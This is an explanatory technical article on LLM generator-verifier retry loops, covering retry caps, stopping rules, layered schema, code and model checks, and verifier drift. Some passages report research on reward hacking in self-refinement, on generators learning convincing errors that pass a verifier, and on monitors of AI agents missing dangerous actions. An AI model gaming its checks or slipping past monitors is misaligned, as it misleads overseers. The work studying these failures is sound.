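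A developer could give the generator the option to keep its answer despite the feedback, but some models will then hardly ever change anything. In one of Zhang's tests, OLMo 3 7B had the options KEEP and CHANGE for 1,319 maths answers. It never chose CHANGE, and its score stayed at 533. For the restaurant, it makes sense to let the generator reject only the verifier's feedback, because there is usually nothing to dispute when the menu lookup finds no guacamole. If the generator's reply to the verifier is that the customer wanted avocado on both bowls, someone should ask the customer.

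### Editing one field or rewriting everything

Even when the feedback is right, the generator may damage other parts of the output while making the repair, and a longer output gives it more to copy correctly. Davineni (2026), in *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML*, measured this on configuration files for Kubernetes, a system that runs software on many computers. In each of 83 tasks, the model had to change a single value, such as the number of copies of a program to run. Nearly all the tasks used the same file of about 9,300 tokens. Two models tried every task five times.

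| Method | Gemini 3.7 Flash, correct | Claude Sonnet 5, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the whole file | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| Write a list of changed lines (a *diff*) | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Same, with up to two retries and the error message | 9.2% | 10.8% |

When Flash rewrote the file, it nearly always altered something it should have left alone. Its very low score may be unreliable, though. Sonnet also scored 2.4% in an early run because a length limit cut off its output, and Flash may have had a similar problem even with the higher limit.

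Sonnet usually copied the file correctly, but on six of the 83 tasks, some attempts were right while others dropped or changed a field.

Most diffs failed because the line numbers were wrong. A more tolerant tool applied 96% of Sonnet's diffs, but about one in seven of these produced a wrong file without an error message. Retrying with the error message helped only a little, because the model had to write another diff and often made the same kind of mistake.

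Davineni instead has the model name only the resource, the field and the new value. Ordinary code then finds the field and replaces the value, or refuses if the target is missing or ambiguous. The code was correct in all 415 runs, but it was given the right change each time, so the test didn't measure how often a model would name the wrong field or value.

For JSON, a standard called JSON Patch does a similar job. As *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026) explains, a patch is a list of operations, each with a type (such as replace, add or remove), a path to the part that should change and, where needed, a new value. To take the avocado off one of the two bowls, the generator could write:

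```json
[
  { "op": "replace", "path": "/items/0/quantity", "value": 1 },
  { "op": "add", "path": "/items/-",
    "value": { "item": "vegan bowl", "quantity": 1, "add": [] } }
]
```

The first operation reduces the line with avocado to one bowl, and the second adds a plain bowl at the end of the list. The peanut allergy stays in the order because the patch doesn't change it.

The program can also enforce this protection. *PatchOptic for Shared-State LLM Workflows with Projected Views and Verified Structured Updates* (2026) uses a prompt to request minimal patches and list the paths the model may change, then enforces these limits in code. If the verifier flags only the avocado, the restaurant could restrict the patch to paths that begin with `/items`.

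Small edits have their own risk, because one change often requires another. If the generator wrote only the first operation above, the customer would get one bowl instead of two. The order would still fit the schema and pass the menu lookup, so the verifier would have to catch the missing bowl. If the schema also included the total price, the price might need to change too, and a patch restricted to `/items` couldn't update it.

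For an order of two bowls, having a strong model rewrite the whole object is probably fine if the program compares the old and new versions and flags any change outside the fields named in the feedback. Patches are more useful for long outputs, such as the documents with thousands of values in the extraction tests, because every full rewrite gives the model thousands of chances to miscopy a value.

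## How many retries help, and when should the loop stop?

The loop in the previous section needs a value for `max_calls`. A higher value gives the generator more chances to get the order right, but also makes it more likely that the check will accept a wrong one. In this section, an attempt is any call to the generator, so three attempts are the first call and two retries.

### Resampling until the check accepts

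Resampling is the easiest case to calculate, because each attempt at an order is independent of the others. Let *p* be the chance that an output is right, *t* the true accept rate and *f* the false accept rate. An attempt can end in three ways:

- The output is right and the check accepts it, with probability *a* = *tp*.
- The output is wrong and the check accepts it, with probability *f*(1 − *p*).
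- The check rejects the output, with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* = *a* + *f*(1 − *p*).

To deliver a right output on attempt *k*, the loop needs *k* − 1 rejections followed by a right output that passes. The probability of this is (1 − *s*)^(*k*−1) × *a*. Adding up these probabilities for attempts 1 to *N* gives a geometric series, and its sum is the chance of delivering a right output within *N* attempts:

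(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

The first factor, *a*/*s*, is the precision from the first section, and more attempts don't change it. The second factor is the chance that the check accepts any of the *N* attempts, and it approaches 1 as *N* grows. The chance of delivering a right output therefore can't exceed *a*/*s*.

Stroebl and colleagues pointed out this limit in 2024, when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones with enough attempts. The exact formula comes from Iyengar, who also gives a version for several generators. Without a cap, the loop needs 1/*s* attempts on average (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, 2026).

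### An easy order and a hard one

Suppose the restaurant's check accepts 90% of right orders and 20% of wrong ones. The generator gets an easy order right 60% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. For the easy order, the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted (*a*) is 0.54, and the chance that it is accepted at all (*s*) is 0.62. With more retries, the chance of ending with an accepted, right order approaches a limit of *a*/*s*, which is 0.87. For the hard order, *a* is 0.09 and *s* is 0.27, so the limit is 0.33.

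| Attempts allowed | Easy: right | Easy: wrong | Easy: withheld | Hard: right | Hard: wrong | Hard: withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 8% | 38% | 9% | 18% | 73% |
| 2 | 75% | 11% | 14% | 16% | 31% | 53% |
| 3 | 82% | 12% | 5% | 20% | 41% | 39% |
| 5 | 86% | 13% | 1% | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| No limit | 87% | 13% | 0% | 33% | 67% | 0% |

Retries are worthwhile for the easy order. Going from one attempt to three raises the share of right deliveries by 28 percentage points and the share of wrong ones by 4. For the hard order, the same two retries add 11 points of right deliveries and 23 of wrong ones. The generator rarely produces a right hard order, so retrying mostly creates more chances for the verifier to accept a wrong one.

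A better check does more for the hard order than extra attempts. Suppose the restaurant adds a second check with the same accept rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first one's. If an order has to pass both, *t* falls to 0.81 and *f* to 0.04. With three attempts, the chance that the hard order comes out right rises from 20% to 22%, and the chance that it comes out wrong falls from 41% to 10%. The restaurant withholds the order 69% of the time. Real verifiers share many of their errors, as the eight judges that Iyengar studied did, so the gain would be smaller in practice. A menu lookup is more likely than another model to make different mistakes.

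### A rejection is evidence that the task is hard

A developer usually doesn't know which orders are hard, but each rejection makes it more likely that an order is hard, because the check rejects attempts at hard orders more often. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on short programming tasks. The generator is right 87% of the time on the 58% of tasks they call easy, and 13% of the time on the rest. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones.

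The next table gives the calculated outcome of each attempt, assuming the tests have rejected all the earlier ones. The last column gives the break-even ratio of the harm from a wrong program to the benefit from a right one. Above that ratio, the attempt is not worthwhile. A task with no accepted program counts as zero.

| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Break-even point |
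|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% | 0.7 |
| 4 | Over 99% | 13% | 22% | 0.6 |

A single rejection raises the chance that the task is hard from 42% to 83%. By the third attempt, a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the developer should stop after two attempts. If it does ten times as much harm, even the first attempt isn't worthwhile.

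Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real programs. They drew 200 programs for each task, shuffled their order 1,000 times, and gave one point for delivering a right program and a penalty for delivering a wrong one. With a penalty of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared, even though extra attempts weren't penalized. With a low penalty, the best number varied a good deal between models. It was much higher for Code Llama because the share of wrong programs among the accepted ones grew slowly with more attempts, which Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain.

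The limit also restricts how much retries can make up for a weak generator. If 80% of the programs accepted from a weak model are correct, no number of attempts will match a stronger model that is correct 85% of the time on its first attempt.

### Planning from a labelled pilot

A developer needs *p*, *t* and *f* to choose a cap with the formula, but using an average *p* gives a misleading answer. In Iyengar's example, Llama 3 8B solves maths problems from one benchmark 27% of the time on average. Ten attempts at each problem produce at least one right answer for 61% of them, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. If every problem were equally hard, the figure would be 96%.

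Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, therefore estimates how difficulty varies from one task to another:

1. The developer draws typically 8 to 64 outputs for each of a set of example tasks, labels every output as right or wrong, and records the check's verdicts.
2. The software estimates from this pilot how *p*, *t* and *f* vary between tasks, and how often different generators fail on the same ones.
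3. For every combination the budget allows, it predicts the share of tasks solved. The combinations differ in the generators, the number of attempts, the number of verdicts per output or the verifier's threshold.
4. The developer uses the combination with the best prediction.

On tasks outside the pilot, a version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible choice in every setting. Each fixed rule that Iyengar tried, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short of the best choice in at least one setting. Maximum verification, with nine verdicts per output, was never the best choice. However, the pilot has to resemble later use.

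Whether a verifier helps can depend on the number of attempts. With one attempt, the chance of delivering a right output is *p* without a check and *tp* with one, so a check can't raise it. The software-repair agent from the section on what verifiers miss dropped from 32.5% to 25.1%, so its verifier accepted about 77% of the repairs that worked. SPLIT used no verifier for a single attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. However, Iyengar counts a withheld repair as a failure, just like a wrong one. A company that would rather have no repair than a faulty one might still want the verifier on a single attempt.

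Iyengar also derives a bound that is useful for small numbers of attempts. Compared with a check that never accepts a wrong output, a check with false accept rate *f* lowers the success rate over *N* attempts by at most *N* × *f*. With a false accept rate of 1% and three attempts, the reduction is at most three percentage points. The limit therefore matters little if the check very rarely accepts wrong outputs and the cap on attempts is low.

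If the verifier gives scores, the program can also make all *N* attempts and return the one with the highest score. This solved 4.4 percentage points more of the software repairs than the best fixed threshold with 16 attempts. On difficult science questions, it did worse than a single judge's verdict (about 43% against 46 to 49%) because some of the highest scores went to wrong answers.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that accuracy on a given problem depends on how the verifier's true accept rate changes with its false accept rate as the threshold moves. They also find that results with few attempts generally can't predict results with many. A few attempts probably show little about how the verifier behaves at its highest scores, which decide the outcome when there are many outputs to choose from. Testing the retry cap that the program will use is safer than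 extrapolating from a smaller one.

### What feedback changes

The formula for resampling no longer holds when a retry includes feedback, because the next output depends on the last one and on what the check objected to. Both *p* and *f* can change from one attempt to the next. If *a*ₖ and *s*ₖ are the values on attempt *k*, the chance of delivering a right output becomes

*a*₁ + (1 − *s*₁)*a*₂ + (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)*a*₃ + …

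Feedback can raise *p* by identifying what the generator should correct. It can also raise *f* if it reveals what the verifier accepts and the generator then produces convincing errors. The next table shows both effects over three attempts at the hard order, again with made-up numbers.

| On the two retries | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes (resampling) | 20% | 41% | 39% |
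| *p* rises from 0.1 to 0.5 | 57% | 29% | 15% |
| *p* rises to 0.5 and *f* from 0.2 to 0.5 | 52% | 42% | 7% |
| Only *f* rises to 0.5 | 19% | 66% | 15% |

Feedback that improves the generator can exceed the limit for resampling, which was 33% for this order. In the third row, the restaurant delivers far more right orders than with resampling but about as many wrong ones. If the restaurant counted only the orders that pass, the third row would seem better than the second.

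In *AgentV-RL* (2026), a verifier's critiques guided revisions of maths solutions, and most of the improvement came in the first one or two rounds. At best, a round of revision corrected 41.6% of the wrong solutions. The share of correct solutions that a round made wrong was as low as 0.6%.

*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) reports how retries help an agent choose the right tool among distracting ones. The agent scored 0.50 without a retry and 0.57 with one plain retry. Removing the failed tool before the retry raised the score to 0.63, and two retries with the results of the failed calls gave 0.70. The last figure combines an extra attempt with better information, so it doesn't show how much the information added. The gain from the plain retry was surprisingly small, since a second attempt at the failed tasks would have brought the score to 0.75 if every task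 had the same 50% chance on each attempt.

When a check makes no mistakes, feedback can only speed up the search. In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) tested this with a conventional program, rather than a language model, that repairs small logical formulas. After each wrong attempt, the checker returned an input for which the formula gave the wrong result, and the program skipped every candidate that failed on the same input. This reduced the average number of checks from 1,094 to about 10. The program solved the same 2,187 tasks with and without this feedback, because the checker never accepted a wrong formula or rejected a right one.

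The evidence that *f* rises is less direct. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), the same language model revised essays and, in a separate role, supplied the feedback and ratings. The ratings rose while the quality judged by people stagnated or fell. The effect depended on the model's size and on how much context the writer and evaluator shared. Ratings aren't accept rates, but a program that accepts essays above a fixed rating would accept more and more poor ones.

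Training against a verifier has a similar effect. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that the false accept rate fell from 71.9% to 1.2% when the verifier had to commit to its own answer first.

### Repairs that make things worse

A loop with feedback can also spoil a right answer that the verifier has rejected by mistake. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*. They made a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, revise its answers to school maths problems for five rounds, whatever the verifier decided. In normal conditions, the first round repaired 42% of wrong answers (the recovery rate, *r*) and spoiled 2% of right ones (the harm rate, *h*). Accuracy rose from 74.0% to 87.5% over the five rounds. If both rates had stayed the same, it would have reached about 94%, so the answers still wrong in later rounds were probably harder to repair.

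Wu and colleagues then ran a stress test in which the generator revised its answer using an altered copy of the problem, while the verifier kept the original. In one problem, a charge applied every 10 minutes. The first answer, 75 dollars, was right, but only four of eight verdicts accepted it. The altered copy changed the interval to 17 minutes, and six of eight verdicts accepted the revised answer, 40 dollars, which was wrong. Accuracy over all the problems fell from 70.0% to 11.6% in five rounds.

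The test is artificial, but a similar mismatch could occur in practice, for instance if the retry prompt cuts off part of the customer's message. Stopping as soon as most verdicts accepted an answer kept accuracy at 69.0%, so most of the drop in accuracy came from revising answers that the verifier would have accepted.

Wu and colleagues also derive a more precise stopping rule, which applies the threshold from the previous section, *r*/(*r* + *h*), to each answer separately. Their program uses the eight verdicts to estimate the chance that the current answer is right, updates the estimate after each revision, and stops once the estimate reaches the threshold. The threshold was 95% in normal conditions and 29% in the stress test, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right would be revised again in normal conditions but not in the stress test. With this rule, accuracy in the stress test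 was 72.2%, which isn't clearly better than never revising.

The rule depends on a verifier that can tell right answers from wrong ones. A Llama model used as the verifier accepted 39% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones, and the estimates based on its verdicts were so poor that accuracy fell from 80.3% to 22.3%. A simpler rule, which keeps the old answer unless the new one gets at least five more of the eight verdicts, held accuracy at 79.3%. In normal conditions, this caution reduced the benefit of revising, and accuracy reached 81.0% instead of 87.5%.

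### Time and money

Zhang and colleagues used Gecko, the simulator for tool calls, to measure the effect of retries with feedback. They varied the maximum number of retries from zero to three on simple tasks that need one tool call, with GPT-4o as the generator.

| | No retries | Up to three retries |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 92.25% | 96.50% |
| Time per task | 7.5 seconds | 18.1 seconds |
| Cost per task | 1.0 cent | 2.6 cents |

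The retries removed more than half of the errors, and most of that gain came from the first retry. Each additional solved task cost about 37 cents and took about four minutes of computing time. That is well worth it for a bank transfer, but a restaurant with customers waiting at the counter might prefer to stop after one retry and ask the customer.

### Stopping rules

**A fixed cap** is the simplest rule, and every loop needs one in case nothing else ends it. Suppose the restaurant takes 1,000 orders, 800 like the easy order above and 200 like the hard one. It resamples each order up to the cap and passes any that still fail to its staff.

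| Attempts allowed | Right deliveries | Wrong deliveries | Passed to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 100 | 450 |
| 2 | 627 | 151 | 222 |
| 3 | 699 | 179 | 122 |
| 5 | 744 | 208 | 48 |

The second attempt adds 177 correct deliveries and 51 wrong ones, while the fourth and fifth together add 45 correct and 29 wrong. A cap of two or three attempts looks reasonable here, but a restaurant that mainly wants to avoid wrong orders should stop after one if its staff have time to handle the remaining orders.

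**A repeated error** is a good reason to stop before the cap. If the generator writes "guacamole" again after the menu lookup has rejected it, another call with the same message is unlikely to help. Extra calls didn't help in the text adventures either when the model received only the raw error message. The program can detect a repeat by comparing the new order and error with the previous ones. It should then either stop or change the message, for example by adding the list of permitted additions. If a verifier keeps rejecting the same order, the verifier may be wrong, so a person should look at the order.

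The restaurant should withhold an accepted order if it is too likely to be wrong. If a wrong order does *c* times as much harm as a right one does good, an attempt is worthwhile only if *a* is greater than *c* × *f*(1 − *p*). So *c* must be below 6.75 for the easy order and below 0.5 for the hard one. If *c* is 9, the restaurant shouldn't rely on this check even for easy orders, because the check's false accept rate would have to be below 15%.

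When Gecko's retries run out, the agent still carries out the task as it would have done without Gecko, even though no simulated attempt has passed. This makes sense on a benchmark, where a failed task is scored no worse than an abandoned one, but a restaurant that did the same would send the kitchen an order that its check had just rejected several times.

A retry also can't undo some actions, such as leaking a password. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* therefore doesn't count a later success if the first call was destructive or irreversible. Retries are safe only if the program checks the output before acting on it or tests it in a simulation.

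**Asking the user** is the best choice when the request lacks information. If the customer didn't say how many bowls the team wants, retrying can't supply the number. The program should ask as soon as the generator or the verifier flags the quantity as unclear, rather than use up its calls first. Otherwise the generator may eventually output a guess that the verifier accepts. The customer's answer adds new information, so the restaurant can restart its count of attempts from zero.

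**Passing the order to a person** makes sense when the customer has been clear and the program still fails. The person should see the customer's words and the check's feedback as well as the latest rejected order, because that order is seldom right. In the example with a cap of three attempts, it is right in only about 8 of the 122 cases that reach the staff.

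## How do the layers work together?

The retry loop runs the schema check first, then the code rules, then the verifier. The code rules can't come before the schema check because they read fields such as `order["items"]` and would crash if one were missing. The verifier comes last mainly because it is slow. In the test by Bąba and Chudziak, it took 2.8 seconds, compared with about a thousandth of a second for code.

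To find the cheaper order for two checks, let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be what they cost per output, in time or money, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ the shares of all outputs that they reject. Running the first check first costs *c*₁ + (1 − *r*₁)*c*₂ on average, because the second check runs only on what the first accepts. The other order costs *c*₂ + (1 − *r*₂)*c*₁. The first sum is smaller when

*c*₁/*r*₁ < *c*₂/*r*₂.

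With the times above and a verifier that rejects a tenth of all outputs, the code should run before the verifier even if it rejects only one output in 10,000. A code rule that waits five seconds for another company's server and rejects 1% of outputs should run after it.

Code checks can also prompt much of the correction. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) describes an agent in which models judged only output that code had already accepted. Code made eight of the nine rejections that led to a new answer that passed, and it did so without calling a model. The pilot used only five questions and a small model, which made many crude mistakes that code can catch. In informal runs with larger models, more of the errors were ones that only a model could catch.

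Some systems also use their cheapest checks first. *Data Agents* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a database system that uses a similarity score to accept clear matches and reject clear mismatches. A small model then filters the uncertain cases, and a strong model examines those that remain. This saves more money than the restaurant's arrangement, where an order has to pass every check, but no later check can catch a wrong match that the system accepts based on the similarity score.

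### What each layer can assume

An output that passes the schema check has every required field, each with the right type, so the code rules that follow don't need to check for this. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a database of facts about plants and animals that works this way. The database stores a value only if it has the right type and belongs to a trait on a fixed list, so later stages don't need to check either condition.

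An order that passes the code rules should contain only dishes the kitchen serves, so the verifier doesn't need to check that again. The order may still include dishes the customer didn't ask for, or have an incomplete allergy list. The exact checks can also be wrong, because a programmer can make a mistake in them. Bąba and Chudziak point out that mature proof checkers have had bugs that let invalid proofs through.

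Passing the checks on each step is also weak evidence that the final answer is right. One of Afoud and Wu's questions required the agent to identify an Italian navigator who had explored a coast for England. The agent picked the wrong person in the second step and based the third step on that mistake, which led it to James Cook. Both answers had the right type and appeared in the source texts, so they passed every check.

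Each layer relies on the checks made by the earlier layers. Those checks apply only to the exact output that passed them, so if the model rewrites its output, the new version has to start again with the schema check.

### A thousand orders

In a made-up example of 1,000 orders, 30 break the schema, 50 fit the schema but break a code rule, 120 pass both checks but contradict the customer's request, and 800 are correct. The schema check catches all 30 schema errors, the code rules catch all 50 rule violations, and both accept every correct order. The verifier catches 65% of the orders that contradict the request and rejects 2% of the correct ones.

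| Orders left after | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Schema check | 800 | 170 | 17.5% |
| Code rules | 800 | 120 | 13.0% |
| Verifier | 784 | 42 | 5.1% |

The verifier lowers the share of wrong orders from 13% to about 5%, but also rejects 16 correct ones. Running the other checks first reduces the number of verifier calls by 80.

The three layers reject 174 orders in total. Suppose the program asks the generator for each of these once more, and the new orders are right or wrong in the same proportions as the first thousand. If they go through all three layers, the kitchen gets another 136 right orders and 7 wrong ones. The share of wrong orders stays at 5.1%, because resampling doesn't change precision. (The real result would be worse, since rejected orders tend to be the harder ones.)

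About 14 of the new orders would break the schema or a code rule. Even if the verifier, working on its own, caught 65% of these, five would get through, and one of those might crash the program that receives it. Repeating the first two checks on all 174 takes a fraction of a second.

### When miss rates multiply

The restaurant could add a second verifier with the same accept rates to catch some of the remaining 42 wrong orders. Each verifier misses 35% of the orders that contradict the request, so it is tempting to multiply and expect the pair to miss 12%, or 15 of the 120. But the share that both miss is

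*m*₁ × *m*₂′,

where *m*₁ is the first verifier's miss rate and *m*₂′ is the second one's miss rate on the errors that the first has missed. Multiplying the two ordinary miss rates is correct only if *m*₂′ is also 35%, which means that the first verifier's misses are no harder for the second than other errors are.

If two verifiers each have a 35% chance of missing any of 120 errors, and their verdicts are independent, about 15 wrong orders get past both. More get through if some errors are harder to catch than others, even if the two verdicts on any given order are still independent. Suppose each verifier misses 10% of 60 easy errors and 60% of 60 hard ones, which still averages 35%. Both then miss 1% of the easy errors and 36% of the hard ones, so about 22 wrong orders get through. If both models also tend to misread the same phrases, such as "only one with avocado", the number is higher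 still, and it reaches 42 if they make identical mistakes.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested combinations of checks on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. A set of text-matching rules combined with one model missed about as many dangerous actions as multiplying their separate miss rates predicts. Two models together missed several times as many as predicted, and choosing them from different companies helped little. Yang found no link between the rules' mistakes and the models' mistakes, but had too few cases to show that they were independent.

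Independence isn't enough either. The standard rules weren't written for cloud services, and they missed 53% of the dangerous actions involving them. Even if its errors are independent of the model's, a layer like that lets through about half of what the model misses.

Yang also shows that a layer's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to what it adds to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but caught none of the dangerous actions that three models had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns caught a few of these, even though it missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself.

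### Filtering or repairing

A verifier on its own can't produce more correct orders. In the example of 1,000 orders, it lowers the *yield*, the number of correct orders delivered, from 800 to 784.

InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, an article from November 2026, reports the same pattern in a benchmark of six reliability layers. Voting and self-correction withheld doubtful records but didn't recover accuracy. Checks by fixed code did better than paid models, and the first extraction step limited how much the whole pipeline could deliver. The article recommends improving that step before adding more checks, and replacing generation with lookups where possible. For example, a restaurant can let customers tap a dish on a screen, so no model has to work out which dish they mean.

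Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, measured how much a loop can repair. The study covers Leni, an AI business analyst, and Dastidar runs the company that makes it. It starts with a model of a task with several steps, each of which is right with probability *p*. With the verifier's accept rates *t* and *f*, and the recovery and harm rates *r* and *h* for the steps it rejects, the chance that a step ends up right is

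*p*′ = *p*(1 − (1 − *t*)*h*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*r*.

The first part covers correct steps that survive the check, and the second covers wrong steps that the loop catches and repairs. The loop helps if (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*r* > *p*(1 − *t*)*h*.

If each step is correct 95% of the time, a ten-step task succeeds 60% of the time. A verifier that catches a fifth of the errors and never rejects a correct step raises this to 65%, if the retry loop fixes three quarters of the errors caught. If the verifier also rejects 10% of correct steps and the retry loop makes a fifth of those wrong, the success rate falls to 53%. Dastidar's data don't yet confirm that the effect grows with the number of steps.

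The most detailed results come from 400 spreadsheet tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 edits the workbook using a Python library that writes formulas but doesn't calculate them. A separate program, LibreOffice, then calculates every formula, and a small model trained for this job compares the results with the task. If something looks wrong, Opus gets a chance to fix it. The loop ran on 397 of the tasks:

| | Right | Wrong |
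|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepted | 357 | 32 |
| Verifier rejected | 0 | 8, of which 6 were repaired |

The six repairs raised the score from 89.75% to 91.25%. Better prompts and software around the model had contributed far more, since Opus alone scored 80.25% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. The verifier accepted 80% of the incorrect workbooks. Catching and fixing those 32 would add eight percentage points, while fixing the two it rejected that were not repaired would add half a point.

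### What the check brings in

The loop repaired six workbooks because LibreOffice supplied numbers that Opus didn't have when it wrote the formulas. Most of the earlier successes also relied on outside information, such as the list of possible commands in the text adventures or the simulated results that Gecko's judge used. Self-review and voting add no outside information, which probably explains InfoQ's result.

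The choice of observer seems to matter too. When Opus, instead of the small model, compared the recalculated values with the task, the loop repaired two workbooks instead of six. This was a single run, and it doesn't show whether the small model did better because it was trained for the job or because it hadn't written the formulas.

Another of Dastidar's benchmarks fits the explanation less well. BullshitBench tests whether a model rejects questions that rest on a made-up premise. Leni splits each question into claims and judges each one before answering, without looking anything up, which raised Opus's score from 87% to 97%. The improvement may come from better instructions rather than new facts, because the system was told to look for false premises and the plain model was not.

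New evidence doesn't guarantee a large gain. *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) added checks to an AI programmer, such as whether the files named in its plan exist and whether the required libraries are installed. With the checks, the score from a model judge rose from 3.51 to 3.66 out of 5. But in a blind comparison on six tasks, people preferred the version without the checks 19 times and the version with them 8 times, with 33 ties. On a standard set of 300 software faults, a simpler version of the AI programmer fixed 56.5% without the checks and 58.2% with them, a difference of about five faults that could be chance. The AI programmer could already open files and run commands, so it may already have had access to much of the evidence.

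*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix uses one model to write a sentence on why a viewer might like a title, and others to judge it. If a judge rejects the sentence, the judge's reason goes into the next prompt. The team tuned the judges' instructions on about 900 examples that people had labelled, with explanations of what was wrong with the bad ones. The team counted a rejection for the wrong reason as an error, because it would have misdirected the next attempt.

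Over 75% of the sentences passed within three retries. In a test with four generators, pass rates levelled off after three or four retries, and the weakest generator's rate stayed below 50% even after twelve. The pass rates are based on the judges' own verdicts, so some of the gain may come from sentences that pass without being better.

Code can check a model's output against the source text. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a system that looks up every extracted value in the original document and checks that the lines of an invoice add up to the total. This catches invented values that a model would accept as plausible. But the title overstates what these checks can do. In the extraction test with the investor's holdings, the outdated figure of 181,170 was in the document, so the lookup would have accepted it.

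### Cost and delay

Checking citations with a model costs about a hundred times as much as using rule-based tools, according to *HALLMARK*. Running the model as an agent multiplies the cost by another 2.2 to 4.4. One rule-based tool had a comparable balance of caught errors and false alarms without a model.

Retries can make a cheap generator expensive. Verma ran a three-step task in which every failed validation led to another attempt, up to three times per step. Claude Opus 4.8 needed 3.04 attempts on average, just above the minimum of three, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, needed 7.96. Haiku would therefore save money only if its price per attempt were less than about two fifths of Opus's.

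A small verifier can keep the cost down. Dastidar estimates that Leni's spreadsheet verifier costs a tenth as much per call as a leading model, but didn't measure the delay it adds. Taghavi and Bhavani found that the average run in the longer version of the workflow took 37.2 minutes with their checks and 24.0 without them.

If a customer is waiting, the restaurant could start the verifier and the code rules at the same time. This saves little time when the rules take a millisecond, but it helps if a rule has to wait for another company's server. However, the restaurant would sometimes pay for a verdict on an order that the rules reject anyway.

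### When a check itself fails

If the verifier times out or the menu database is offline, the program should hold the order, but this is easy to get wrong in code. In the loop from the section on feedback, each check returns `None` when it finds no problem. A Python function also returns `None` if it catches an error and then ends without returning anything. If the verifier function were written that way, the program would send orders to the kitchen unverified whenever the verifier was down.

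The program should repeat the check that didn't work without asking the generator for a new order. The order may be fine, and feedback such as "connection timed out" might lead the generator to change it. If the check still doesn't work, the program sends the order to the staff along with the reason. Afoud and Wu's design similarly ends every run with either an accepted answer or a refusal identifying the check that blocked the answer, so the calling program can distinguish the two.

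Holding an order for review is safe only if someone reviews it. In Yang's study, models could send an action to a person for review, and one model did so for 47 of 560 dangerous actions. It missed 1.4% of the 560 if those reviews count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. The lower figure applies only if a reviewer is there.

Netflix drops a sentence that still fails after the last retry, because a bad explanation damages trust, which is worse than a missed opportunity. A restaurant can't drop an order as easily, so it needs enough staff for days when the verifier is down.

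### Testing the checks again

Updating a model to a new version can make it a much worse verifier for some tasks. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had models score proposals for machine-learning research, then replaced each model with its successor. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of its top group differed from the previous version's. It still wrote a specific assessment of each proposal, so someone who read only the explanations might not have noticed the problem. It could still tell good program code from bad.

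Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 test calls on labelled cases before a new version goes into use. If all scores have shifted but their order is unchanged, the developer can adjust the threshold. If the order has changed, the new model has to score everything again. If the scores no longer distinguish good outputs from bad ones, the developer shouldn't use the new version for that task. A verifier that only answers "pass" or "fail" could break in the same way by passing everything, which would look like an improvement in the generator's output.

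The model can also change without the developer's knowledge. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but an older version answered in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of these, the only sign was a field that records which model responded. A program should therefore log that field on every call.

A verifier can start to agree less with people even when its model stays the same. *PromptOps* (2026) describes how this can happen when the incoming cases change, for instance when a restaurant starts catering for offices and gets longer orders. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes finding the cause with a fixed set of human-labelled cases. If the verdicts on these cases shift, the verifier has changed. But a fixed set can't show that customers have started asking for something new, so the restaurant also needs fresh examples.

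| Cause | Verdicts on the fixed cases | Fresh cases labelled by people |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier changed | Shift | Agreement with people may fall |
| The requests changed | Stay about the same | Agreement with people may fall |
| The generator got worse | Stay about the same | More first attempts are wrong |

Netflix collects about 300 fresh labels a week while its tests are running. Kong and colleagues interpret a lasting drop in first attempts that pass as a sign that the generator has got worse. But a stricter verifier would cause the same drop, and the fixed cases can help tell the two causes apart.

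The labelled set should contain a much higher share of errors than normal traffic. In the example with 1,000 orders, a random sample of 300 orders that reach the verifier would include only about 39 wrong ones, so a measured catch rate of 65% could be off by 15 percentage points either way. With 100 wrong orders, the margin is about nine points. Just over half of Netflix's 900 examples are bad for a similar reason. The accept rates measured on such a set are useful, but the precision isn't, because errors are rarer in real orders.

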